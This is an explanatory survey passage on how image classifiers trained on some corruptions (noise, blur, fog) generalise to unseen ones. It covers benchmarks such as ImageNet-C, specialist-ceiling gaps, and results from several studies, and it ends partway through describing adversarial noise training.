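# Invariance to seen and unseen image corruptions, and why training on a corruption set may not generalise

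## Seen and unseen corruptions: what is being measured

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Most classifiers lose accuracy when noise, blur or fog degrades the photograph, even when a person could still easily name the object. The common remedy is to degrade some of the training images and keep their labels. This usually works for the degradations used in training, but whether it helps with others depends a good deal on which ones.

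In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained one on the original photographs and the other on the same photographs with Gaussian noise, a small random amount added independently to every pixel. The network trained with noise correctly classified 69.6% of noisy test images, against 44.9% for the other network. It also did far better on two other kinds of noise, but it did worse on images with artificial fog, where its accuracy was 47.4%, against 57.2% for the network trained without noise.

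### Corruptions, invariance and robustness

A *nuisance transformation* is a change to an image that leaves the correct label the same. *Visual Representations* (2014) points out that whether a change is a nuisance depends on the task. The viewer's position relative to a scene is irrelevant to naming the objects in it, but a robot needs it to steer through the scene. A *corruption* is a nuisance transformation that degrades the image by a fixed procedure, and its *severity* is the strength of that procedure, often on a scale of 1 to 5. A corruption type is *seen* if the training images included it and *unseen*, or *held out*, if it appears only in testing.

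Corruptions are one source of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the training images and the test images. Specifically, they produce covariate shift. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) describe this as a change in P(X), the distribution of images, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image, stays fixed.

*Invariance* has an exact definition. Let g be a function computed by the network, either its final output or the list of numbers at some internal layer (its *representation* of the image). Then g is invariant to a transformation t if

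$$g(t(x)) = g(x) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga et al., 2023) extends the definition of invariance from a single transformation to a set by requiring the same output under every transformation in the set.

*Robustness* means that accuracy stays high under the transformation. Neither invariance nor robustness guarantees the other. For example, a network that produces the same representation for every image is perfectly invariant to fog, noise and every other corruption, but a classifier using that representation cannot tell a dog from a bus. With 1,000 equally common categories, it would be right 0.1% of the time on both clean and foggy images.

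A network can be robust to a transformation without being invariant to it, as Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) showed in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*. They transformed the training images of only some categories. When very few categories had transformed examples, accuracy on transformed test images of those categories was close to 100%, but the network misclassified most transformed images of the other categories as one of those few. It had apparently learned to use the transformation as a clue to the label, whereas an invariant network would ignore it.

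In practice invariance is a matter of degree. Zaidi and colleagues scored a single neuron by comparing its activity on an image, f(x), with its activity on the transformed image, f(T(x)):

$$h(x) = 1 - \left|\frac{f(T(x)) - f(x)}{f(T(x)) + f(x)}\right|.$$

If a neuron's activity is 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the blurred one, its invariance is 1 − 0.2/1.4, or about 0.86. The average includes only images that activate the neuron, since a neuron that never responds is trivially invariant.

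### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most of the experiments need a common set of corruptions. The standard one comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruption types at five severities to the ImageNet validation images, for 75 test conditions. The paper also provides one extra type per group, so that researchers can tune a method without using the main 15.

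| Group | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

CIFAR-10-C is the small version, built from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories. Training on images this small takes much less compute, so many of the more elaborate designs exist only at this size. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) count 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, the main 15 and the four extras. Papers do not all use the same subset. Yin and colleagues also reported 15 types, but theirs include speckle noise and Gaussian blur and leave out frost.

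The usual summary score is *mean corruption error*, or mCE. For a model f, let E(f, c, s) be its error rate on corruption c at severity s. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick:

$$CE(f,c) = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(f,c,s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(\text{AlexNet},c,s)}, \qquad mCE(f) = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE(f,c).$$

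Authors usually multiply the ratio by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports baseline figures in which AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of foggy images and 56.5% of images with altered brightness. A ResNet-50 trained on clean images has a corruption error of 66 on fog, so it misclassifies about 54% of foggy images (0.66 × 81.9). Its corruption error of 57 on brightness corresponds to misclassifying about 32% of those images. Its mCE over all 15 corruption types is 76.7.

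An average like this can hide a failure to generalise to unseen corruptions. In the noise-training example, mean accuracy over the twelve corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. Most of that rise came from the three noise types, while accuracy on fog and contrast fell by around nine points each. Scores for individual corruption types are therefore more useful than the mean for judging transfer.

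The published ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, so every corrupted image also has a little compression damage. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a noise-trained network on the strongest Gaussian noise. It scored 57% when they applied the noise in memory and 10% on the published files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions of the images. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same version.

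Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in the benchmark, so under their protocol all 15 types should be unseen. Many studies of transfer deliberately depart from this by training on some types and holding out the rest. Others depart from it unintentionally, since, as Li and colleagues argue, most ImageNet-C types already occur in the web images used to train current models.

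### Four test conditions

A corrupted test image can differ from the training images in corruption type, severity, both, or neither, which gives four conditions. The examples assume a network trained on Gaussian noise at severities 1 to 3.

| Condition | Example test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seen type, seen severity | Gaussian noise at severity 2 | whether the training worked |
| Seen type, higher severity | Gaussian noise at severity 5 | extrapolation in strength |
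| Unseen type, matched severity | fog at severity 2 | transfer to another type |
| Unseen type, higher severity | fog at severity 5 | transfer and extrapolation at once |

Good results in the top row still involve some generalisation, since the photographs are new and the random noise is freshly drawn, but they don't show how well the network handles fog. Severity has its own row because a network can perform well on a corruption at the strengths it trained on and fail beyond them.

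Yin and colleagues used "all-but-one" training to test networks on an unseen corruption type at matched severity. For each corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, they trained a network on all the other corruptions at that severity and tested it on the one left out. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on held-out contrast from 82.3% to 90.2%, but on held-out fog only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Accuracy on held-out glass blur rose from 56.8% to 85.0%, but the training set still contained several other blurs. Results on "unseen" corruptions should therefore be interpreted with care, because the term covers both close relatives of a training corruption and corruptions wholly unlike any in the training set.

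"Matched severity" is also imprecise. Levels 1 to 5 rank strength within one corruption type but are not calibrated across types. Averaged over the five levels, AlexNet's error is 92.3% on impulse noise and 56.5% on brightness. A model may therefore be less accurate on one type than on another at "severity 3" only because the first is harder.

### The specialist ceiling and the generalisation gap

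The drop from clean accuracy to corrupted accuracy is a poor measure of failure here. The constant classifier described earlier shows no drop, and a classifier with higher clean accuracy has more accuracy to lose. Hendrycks and Dietterich computed a relative version of mCE, which compares each model's increase in error over its clean error with AlexNet's. ResNet-50 scored 105 on it, slightly worse than AlexNet, even though its plain mCE of 76.7 was much better.

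The more serious trouble is that heavy corruption destroys information. If fog has blotted out the object, no training will bring it back, and the lost accuracy is no evidence of failed generalisation. The remedy is to compare the model with a specialist, that is, a model trained on the very corruption and severity in the test. Its accuracy is the *specialist ceiling*, and the *generalisation gap* on corruption c at severity s is

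$$\text{gap}(c,s) = A_{\text{specialist}}(c,s) - A_{\text{model}}(c,s),$$

where A stands for accuracy on the same test images.

Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with strong Gaussian noise, and it scored 77.5% on new images with the same noise. An ordinary network scores 95% on clean images. Suppose another network, trained without noise, scored 70% on the noisy images. Its raw drop from 95% would be 25 points, but its gap to the noise-trained network would be only 7.5 points, so the difficulty of the images would account for most of the drop.

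The ceiling is an estimate and can be too low, which can even make a gap negative. Ford and colleagues' network reached 99.9% on its own noisy training images, so it fitted those far better than new ones, and another training recipe might well beat 77.5%. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, faced the same problem with adversarial distortions, which a program optimises to fool the classifier. Their reference accuracy is the best achieved by training against the distortion in question, even if the best training strength differs from the test strength. They sum a model's accuracy over six strengths and divide by the summed reference accuracy, which applies the same idea as the gap but gives a ratio instead of a difference. The range of strengths mattered, because one of their models seemed well defended against an unfamiliar warping distortion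 when the warping was slight but failed when it was stronger.

Many papers train no specialist, so sometimes we can only bound the gap. Yin and colleagues, for example, list no fog specialist for ImageNet. A network trained on clean photographs scored 57.2% in fog, and one trained on fog should do at least as well. If so, the gap for their noise-trained network is at least 9.8 points.

### Two ways of training for invariance

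The simpler method is *data augmentation*: transform the training images at random, keep the labels, and train as usual. Write ℓ for the ordinary classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network f assigns to the correct label y. Augmentation minimises

$$L_{\text{aug}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{t \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(f(t(x)),\,y)\big],$$

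where 𝔼 means an average and p_train is the distribution from which the training procedure draws transformations. Nothing in this formula asks for equal representations. A network that sends clean and noisy dogs down entirely separate internal paths to the answer "dog" gets full marks.

The other method adds a second term that does compare representations. A *contrastive loss* pulls together the representations of two versions of one image and pushes apart those of different images. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give the standard form. Take N images and make two randomly transformed versions of each, 2N in all. For version i, the *anchor*, the loss is

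$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

Here z_i is the network's representation of version i, scaled to length 1, and j(i) is the index of the other version of the same image, called the *positive*. The dot product z_i · z_j(i) measures similarity and runs from −1 to 1. The sum in the denominator covers every version except the anchor, so it contains the positive and the 2N − 2 versions of other images, called *negatives*. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The full contrastive loss, L_con, is the sum of L_i over all 2N anchors. When it is combined with the classification loss, the total is L = L_class + λL_con, where λ is the weight on the contrastive loss.

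In an example with two images, a dog and a car, the anchor is the clean dog, the positive is the noisy dog, and the negatives are two versions of the car. Let τ be 0.5 and the anchor's similarities to the two cars be 0.1 and 0.

- If the noisy dog has similarity 0.9 to the clean one, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00. The fraction is 6.05/8.27 = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.
- If noise has shifted the representation so that the similarity is only 0.2, the fraction falls to 0.40 and the loss rises to 0.91.
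- If the network gives every image the same representation, all similarities are 1, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10.

So the useless constant solution scores worst of the three despite its perfect invariance, because the negatives rule it out. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved a general version of this. As the number of negatives grows, the loss (minus a constant that depends on that number) approaches a sum of two terms. The first is smallest exactly when the two members of every positive pair have equal representations. The second favours representations spread evenly over the sphere of unit-length vectors, which preserves information about the images.

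Khosla and colleagues compute the contrastive loss on the output of a small extra network, discard that network after training, and classify from the layer before it. This weakens the link between a low loss and an invariant classifier, because nearly equal z vectors do not guarantee nearly equal vectors at the layer the classifier uses.

Both objectives are averages over the transformations sampled in training. Wang and Isola's condition of perfect alignment makes this explicit, since it requires equality only with probability 1 over pairs drawn from the training distribution of positives. If that distribution contains noise but no fog, a network can minimise either loss however it represents foggy images. Training on noise can help with fog only indirectly, through features that happen to resist both. Even combinations of familiar corruptions can fall outside the training distribution.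 In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023), networks trained on single corruptions were tested on several at once, and greater invariance across the single corruptions was not associated with higher accuracy on the combinations.

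## Training on one distortion and testing on another

The most direct test of transfer between corruptions is to train a separate network on each distortion and test each network on all of them. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) did this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* and found that training on one distortion helped little with most others, even between two kinds of noise that look much alike.

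They also wanted to compare networks with people, who call a dog a dog and don't pick from ImageNet's hundred-odd breeds. They therefore grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. This left them about a fifth of the training images, and a random guess is right one time in 16, or 6.25%. They trained every network, a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs, from scratch, using three designs:

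- **One distortion:** nine networks, each with a single kind of image, for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). One network had ordinary colour photographs and serves as the baseline. The others had greyscale, reduced contrast, low-pass filtering (a blur), high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), phase noise (which randomly shifts the waves that make up the image), rotation, uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise.
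- **Uniform noise plus one other:** an equal mix of uniform noise and one other kind of image, for 200 epochs.
- **All but one:** two networks, one trained on everything except uniform noise and the other on everything except salt-and-pepper noise, for 200 epochs.

During training, the strength of each distortion varied randomly over the same levels as in the tests. When a network was tested on the distortion it was trained on, both the type and the strength had therefore appeared in training. The accuracies below are for one intermediate strength per distortion.

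### Specialists and human observers

Human observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of the 16 categories. They completed 82,880 trials across twelve kinds of distortion, with five or six people in most experiments. Three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs matched people on minor colour changes but did worse than them on every other distortion. Under strong uniform noise, one of them, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" almost regardless of the object.

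Training on a distortion reversed the ranking. The table gives percent accuracy for people, the colour-trained baseline, the specialist, and the best network trained on another single distortion.

| Test distortion | People | Colour baseline | Specialist | Best other network (its training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast reduced to 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 89.4 | 39.8 (low-pass) |
| Low-pass filter | 49.8 | 21.1 | 92.6 | 29.9 (contrast) |
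| High-pass filter | 48.5 | 18.9 | 78.4 | 16.4 (contrast) |
| Phase noise | 57.4 | 23.3 | 81.4 | 46.6 (low-pass) |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5 | 36.5 | 89.0 | 43.3 (greyscale) |
| Uniform noise | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 | 10.2 (salt-and-pepper) |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | no data | 6.1 | 79.4 | 7.9 (high-pass) |

Each specialist beat the human observers on its own distortion, by 10 to 43 points in the table. So the distorted images contain enough information to identify the object, and a standard ResNet-50 can learn to use it. Neither lost information nor a weak architecture can explain the low scores in the last column.

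The contest with the specialists was hardly a fair one, since they had 100 epochs of practice on the distortion and the people had about ten minutes. The last column is a better comparison for generalisation. On all six distortions with human data, people did better than every network trained on something else. Geirhos and colleagues take this as proof that broad robustness is possible in principle. People do have a lifetime of experience with blur and poor light, but presumably very little with phase noise. (Li and colleagues' LAION-C, which comes up later, repeats the human comparison with newer models.)

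Training on one distortion usually helped little with another, and sometimes reduced accuracy. Training on low-pass images doubled accuracy on phase noise, from 23.3% to 46.6%, and tripled it on low contrast. Training on rotated images cut accuracy on low-pass images from 21.1% to 8.3%. On high-pass images, every network trained on another single distortion did worse than the colour baseline.

### From one kind of noise to another

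The failure to generalise was most striking between the two types of noise. The network trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which is chance level. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% on uniform noise. The generalisation gaps relative to the specialists were 73 and 70 percentage points, respectively.

Both procedures first convert the photograph to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%, so pixel values lie between 0.35 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Uniform noise then adds a random amount between −0.35 and 0.35 to every pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise instead turns a fifth of the pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged. The typical change per pixel (the root mean square) is about 0.20 for uniform noise and 0.22 for salt-and-pepper noise, so a difference in overall strength can't explain the failure.

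A plausible explanation is that the two types of noise require different strategies. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves four in five pixels intact, and the damaged ones are easy to detect because no genuine pixel is pure black or white, so a network can learn to ignore those values. Uniform noise makes every pixel slightly wrong, so the network has to average over neighbouring pixels. This explanation is a guess that the experiment did not test.

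The networks trained on a single type of noise did badly even on clean photographs. On clean colour photographs, the uniform-noise network scored 8.1% and the salt-and-pepper network 10.4%. On clean greyscale photographs, neither did better than about 10%. Their training included noise-free images, but all of those had 30% contrast, and full contrast was apparently enough to make the networks fail. Their scores of about 8% on rotated images are therefore almost no evidence of how rotation affects them.

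This problem doesn't affect the noise-to-noise result, because both noise tests used grey images at 30% contrast. A network trained half on uniform noise and half on colour photographs also failed to generalise to another type of noise. It scored 97.9% on colour photographs and 84.6% on uniform noise, but only 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise.

The networks trained on mixed distortions did better than the single-distortion networks on the distortions in their training and on a few others. Geirhos and colleagues caution that the mixed networks also trained for twice as long. A network trained on uniform noise alone scored 80.3% on that noise after 100 epochs and 89.8% after 200, so longer training could account for much of the improvement. It did not help with unseen salt-and-pepper noise, on which accuracy was still 6.2% after 200 epochs.

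In the mixed training, adding uniform noise to colour photographs raised accuracy on images at 5% contrast from 13.1% to 46.3%. This apparent success can be explained by the fact that the noisy images all had reduced contrast, so low contrast was partly a seen distortion.

Other experiments have found much better transfer between noises. The Gaussian-noise training in the previous section helped with two other noise types, and *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) reports a similar pattern for ImageNet-C. That study trained networks on 100 ImageNet categories, applying a corruption to half of each training batch, and scored pairs of corruptions by the extent to which robustness to one accompanies robustness to the other. Scores were high between the noises, which include impulse noise, a type closely related to salt-and-pepper noise.

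It is unclear why the two results differ, but noise strength seems a more likely reason than the clean half of each batch. Cutting the contrast to 30% before adding noise makes the noise more than three times as strong relative to the image, and a training method that works for light noise of any kind may fail when the noise is that heavy. The clean half is probably not the reason, since the network trained half on colour photographs also failed. A later section covers cases where noise training helped even with corruptions that are not noise.

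### Leaving one corruption out

In the all-but-one networks of Geirhos and colleagues, training on a varied set of images generalised to an unseen distortion nearly as badly as training on a single distortion. Both networks scored between 71.5% and 95.9% on the eight kinds of image in their training. On the noise left out of training, the network trained without salt-and-pepper noise scored 13.6% and the one trained without uniform noise scored 11.0%. The specialists scored 79.4% and 80.3% on the same noises, which is 66 and 69 points higher. These gaps are probably underestimates, because the specialists trained for only half as many epochs.

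A lack of capacity does not explain the poor generalisation, since one network could learn eight kinds of image at once. But this design left only two distortions out of training. Both were heavy noise, and every network not trained directly on them had failed on them. Generalisation might look better on a broader sample of held-out distortions.

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) tests generalisation to unseen corruptions on a much easier task, classifying small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It uses 31 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog, shifts, rotations and superimposed zigzags. Mu and Gilmer took a small convolutional network already trained on clean digits, fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 30 of the corruptions, and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the held-out corruption rose from 90.4% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning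 on all 31 raised average accuracy to 98.0%, so training on the other 30 gave only about a sixth of that improvement.

That small average gain conceals large movements in both directions. For the 15 corruptions in the final benchmark, Mu and Gilmer list each result separately, along with the accuracy of a specialist:

| Held-out corruption | Clean training | All but this one | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
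| Translation (shifted digit) | 56.3 | 87.4 | 99.1 |
| Canny edges (outlines only) | 67.2 | 74.0 | 99.1 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 96.6 | 99.3 |
| Scaling | 96.0 | 85.4 | 99.4 |
| Stripe (inverted central band) | 91.5 | 75.4 | 99.3 |

Results improved on nine of the 15 corruptions and got worse on six. The gain on shifted digits was by far the largest, perhaps because the training set contained other geometric changes such as rotation and shear. The average over the other 14 corruptions fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.5%.

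Digits are a limited test because a network trained on clean digits already classifies most corrupted ones correctly. But the pattern agrees with the all-but-one results on CIFAR-10-C in the previous section, where the benefit also depended heavily on which corruption was left out of training.

### When one blur helps with another

Two years before the noise experiments, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) reached a more hopeful conclusion about blur in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*. They fine-tuned VGG-16, an image network already trained on ImageNet, for three epochs on different mixtures of sharp and blurred photographs.

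The study used three kinds of blur. Defocus blur spreads each point of the image into a disk, horizontal motion blur spreads it along a short line, and camera-shake blur spreads it along a random curved path. The training set used 10,000 such paths, none of which appeared in the test set. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which is the share of images whose true category is among the network's five highest-ranked guesses.

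| Test images | Original network | Sharp + strong defocus | Sharp + camera shake | Strong defocus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 87.9 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 79.6 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.6 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

Training on camera shake raised accuracy on strong defocus from 61.0% to 82.4%. The network trained only on that defocus scored 88.4%, so the generalisation gap shrank from 27 points to 6. Training on a mix of sharp and defocused images raised accuracy on camera shake from 69.0% to 79.6%, which closed about half of the gap for that distortion. With defocus training, accuracy on horizontal motion fell by almost three points.

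Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute that last result to the direction of the blur. Defocus removes fine detail equally in all directions, while horizontal motion removes it only horizontally. Camera-shake paths run in many directions, and some must be nearly horizontal. This would explain why training on camera shake helped with horizontal motion and training on defocus did not.

They also looked for invariance inside the network by comparing which features were active at five depths for a sharp photograph and a strongly defocused copy. In the original network, the two patterns differed at every depth. After fine-tuning on sharp and defocused images, the patterns still differed in the early layers but were fairly similar in the last. This suggests that the network learned a partly blur-invariant representation. However, the published comparison covers only one photograph and a blur used in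 training, so it doesn't show whether the same layers would respond similarly to a sharp photograph and a copy with horizontal motion blur.

Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise this study more pessimistically. They say it shows that fine-tuning on one type of blur is not enough to generalise to others, and that fine-tuning on several can slightly reduce performance. The data support both points. Training on defocus blur fails on horizontal motion blur, and training on a mix of four defocus strengths gives 87.0% on strong defocus, just below the 88.4% from training on strong defocus alone. But their summary omits the 21-point gain on defocus blur from training on camera shake, one of the clearest cases of transfer in these early experiments.

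### Training sets without clean images

The last column of the blur table shows that accuracy on sharp photographs fell from 90.9% to 16.1% when every training image had strong defocus. Mixing in sharp images prevented this and lowered accuracy on defocused images by half a percentage point. Clean images can thus become an unseen condition, as they did for the noise specialists. An experiment that corrupts every training image may show poor transfer partly because the network can no longer recognise clean objects.

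The largest replication is by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), who tested 204 ImageNet models under a wide range of conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In an appendix, they describe training ResNet-50s for 120 epochs on particular corruptions, mostly from ImageNet-C, choosing a corruption and a severity at random for each image. They conclude that robustness to one corruption, or one set of corruptions, transfers only a little to others, and that overall the models are robust only to what they trained on.

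The published averages cover 38 corruption test sets, counting images corrupted in memory separately from those saved to disk. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 42.1% accuracy. Of the 13 networks trained on a single corruption, eight scored lower than that, even though each network's average included the corruption it was trained on. The network trained on Gaussian noise did best, at 45.6%.

Training on defocus blur gave the worst result, an average accuracy of 18.2% on corrupted images, but it also reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 76.1% to 31.9%. A network that misclassifies two clean photographs in three will do badly on fog whatever it has learned about blur. The networks trained on brightness, spatter and saturation are more informative because their clean accuracy stayed at about 75%. Their averages were 43.9%, 42.8% and 42.4%, all within two points of the baseline, so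 training on one of these corruptions made little difference to accuracy on others.

Taori and colleagues also trained a network on four corruptions together (Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression), and it averaged 51.8%. Those four corruptions make up eight of the 38 test sets. If only those eight had improved, their accuracy would have had to rise by about 46 points on average to produce the whole gain of almost ten points, which is hard to believe when one of the corruptions is as mild as JPEG compression. Some of the gain probably came from similar corruptions that were not in the training set, such as shot noise.

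More recent work suggests that specialising a network in one corruption need not make it much less robust to others. *AR2* (2025) describes a method for repairing a trained network against one corruption at a time, and reports how each repair affects robustness to the other ImageNet-C corruptions. Robustness stayed the same or improved in 138 of 210 cases, and corruption error rose by an average of 0.84% in the rest. Because the 138 cases include those with no change, they are better evidence that a repair can avoid harming robustness to other corruptions than that robustness transfers.

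### A two-feature illustration

A small calculation illustrates how training on one corruption can reduce accuracy on another even when the training works perfectly. It is not evidence of what happens inside a ResNet.

Suppose a classifier has to tell two equally common classes apart using two numbers, feature 1 and feature 2. In one class both features average +1, and in the other both average −1. Each feature varies independently around its average, following a normal distribution with variance 1. A corruption raises the variance of one feature from 1 to 10.

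The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and chooses the first class if the score is positive. For that class the score averages w₁ + w₂, and its variance is w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two features. The accuracy is therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 v_1 + w_2^2 v_2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Accuracy is highest when each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance of its feature. With clean data the best weights are (1, 1). With feature 2 corrupted they are (1, 0.1), because that feature is now ten times as variable.

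| Weights | Clean | Feature 2 corrupted (seen) | Feature 1 corrupted (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), from clean training | 92.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| (1, 0.1), from training with feature 2 corrupted | 86.3% | 85.3% | 63.6% |
| (1, 0), fully invariant to corruption of feature 2 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 62.4% |

Training with feature 2 corrupted raises accuracy on that corruption from 73% to 85%. This training shifts weight to feature 1, so accuracy when feature 1 is corrupted falls from 73% to 64%. A specialist for that second corruption would use weights (0.1, 1) and score 85.3%. Training on the corruption of feature 2 therefore widens the generalisation gap to this specialist from 12.6 points to 21.7.

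Requiring invariance makes this slightly worse. With weights (1, 0), noise on feature 2 does not change the score, so the classifier is exactly invariant to it. But the classifier now depends entirely on feature 1, and accuracy drops to 84% on the seen corruption and 62% on the unseen one.

Whether the training transfers depends on which features the new corruption damages. Suppose a different corruption adds variance 4 to feature 2 and leaves feature 1 alone. The weights (1, 0.1) score 85.8% on it, against 79.3% for (1, 1), so the training transfers. Camera shake and defocus may be related in this way, since both remove fine detail.

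Suppose that training includes both of the original corruptions in equal shares. The two features are then interchangeable, and minimising the usual classification loss again gives a single linear rule weights of (1, 1), with 73% accuracy on each corruption. These weights also maximise the lower of the two accuracies. Unequal weights such as (1, 0.2) give a slightly higher average, 74.6%, but with 84% on one corruption and 65% on the other.

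To do much better on both, the classifier has to detect which feature is corrupted in each case and give it less weight. Sometimes this is clear from the values. If feature 1 is −7 and feature 2 is 1.2, feature 1 is almost certainly corrupted, because −7 lies six standard deviations from the nearer class average. With the weights (1, 1), the score is −5.8 and the classifier chooses the second class. With the weights (0.1, 1), the score is +0.5 and it chooses the first. A deep network could learn to do this because it is not limited to a single linear rule. That would be one way to handle eight distortions at once, which the all-but-one networks did.

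A detector for these two corruptions may not help with a third. Suppose the third adds 2 to both features, as a change in brightness might. The second class now averages +1 on both features, the same as clean examples of the first class, so a detector of extreme values does not flag its examples. The weights (1, 1) score 54%, barely above guessing. A specialist would keep these weights but raise the threshold from 0 to 4, and score 92%.

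## Noise training that carried over to other corruptions

Noise training also provides the best evidence that training on one corruption can improve accuracy on others. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on a mixture of clean and noisy photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Most of that gain came from the three noise types, which resemble the training noise. But accuracy on the other twelve corruptions, none of which appeared in training, also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean photographs barely changed (76.1% before, 75.9% after).

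### Choosing the strength of the noise

Rusak and colleagues added Gaussian noise to half of the images in each training batch. The strength of the noise is its standard deviation, σ, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They fine-tuned a separate network for each of several values of σ and compared the networks on ImageNet-C. The best σ was about 0.5, higher than that of the strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark (0.38).

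They also trained a network on a random mix of the benchmark's five noise strengths. Matching the training noise to the test noise improved the score on Gaussian noise from 58% to 67%, but reduced transfer to the twelve other corruptions, where the score fell from 47.1% to 45.2%.

The 47.1% is probably a little optimistic, because they compared values of σ on the test corruptions themselves. As a check, they trained another network on speckle noise, which is not among the main 15 types. It scored 46.4% on all 15 and 44.5% on the twelve that are not noise, so there was still some transfer, but less.

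The table gives percent accuracy for the original network, the one trained at σ = 0.5, and one trained with a method called adversarial noise training.

| Test corruption | Original | Gaussian noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (seen) | 29 | 58 | 65 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 64 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 37 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 62 |
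| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 43 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 36 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 44 |

Training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy on nine of the twelve non-noise corruptions, made no difference on brightness and contrast, and lowered accuracy on fog by about two points. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 24% to 57%, which is notable because the 2018 networks scored at chance on salt-and-pepper noise, a closely related corruption.

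### Training against a noise generator

A network that copes with Gaussian noise may still fail on other noise. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a second, much smaller network, the generator, to produce the noise that most confuses the classifier. The classifier and the generator pursue opposite goals:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(f_\theta(\text{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y)\big].$$

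Here θ stands for the weights of the classifier f, φ for those of the generator, and p_φ for the distribution of the noise δ that the generator produces. "Clip" means cutting off pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. Training works as follows:

1. The generator takes in Gaussian random numbers and transforms them. It handles each pixel separately, so the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in its neighbours. At the start it puts out ordinary Gaussian noise.
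2. The program rescales the result to a fixed total size, roughly that of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. The generator can therefore change the kind of noise but not its overall strength.
3. Training alternates between adjusting the generator to raise the classifier's loss and adjusting the classifier to lower it.
4. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from saved earlier versions, so that the classifier doesn't lose its robustness to older noise.
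5. Three times per epoch, a new generator, trained from scratch against the current classifier, replaces the old one. This keeps the search from getting stuck on one kind of noise.

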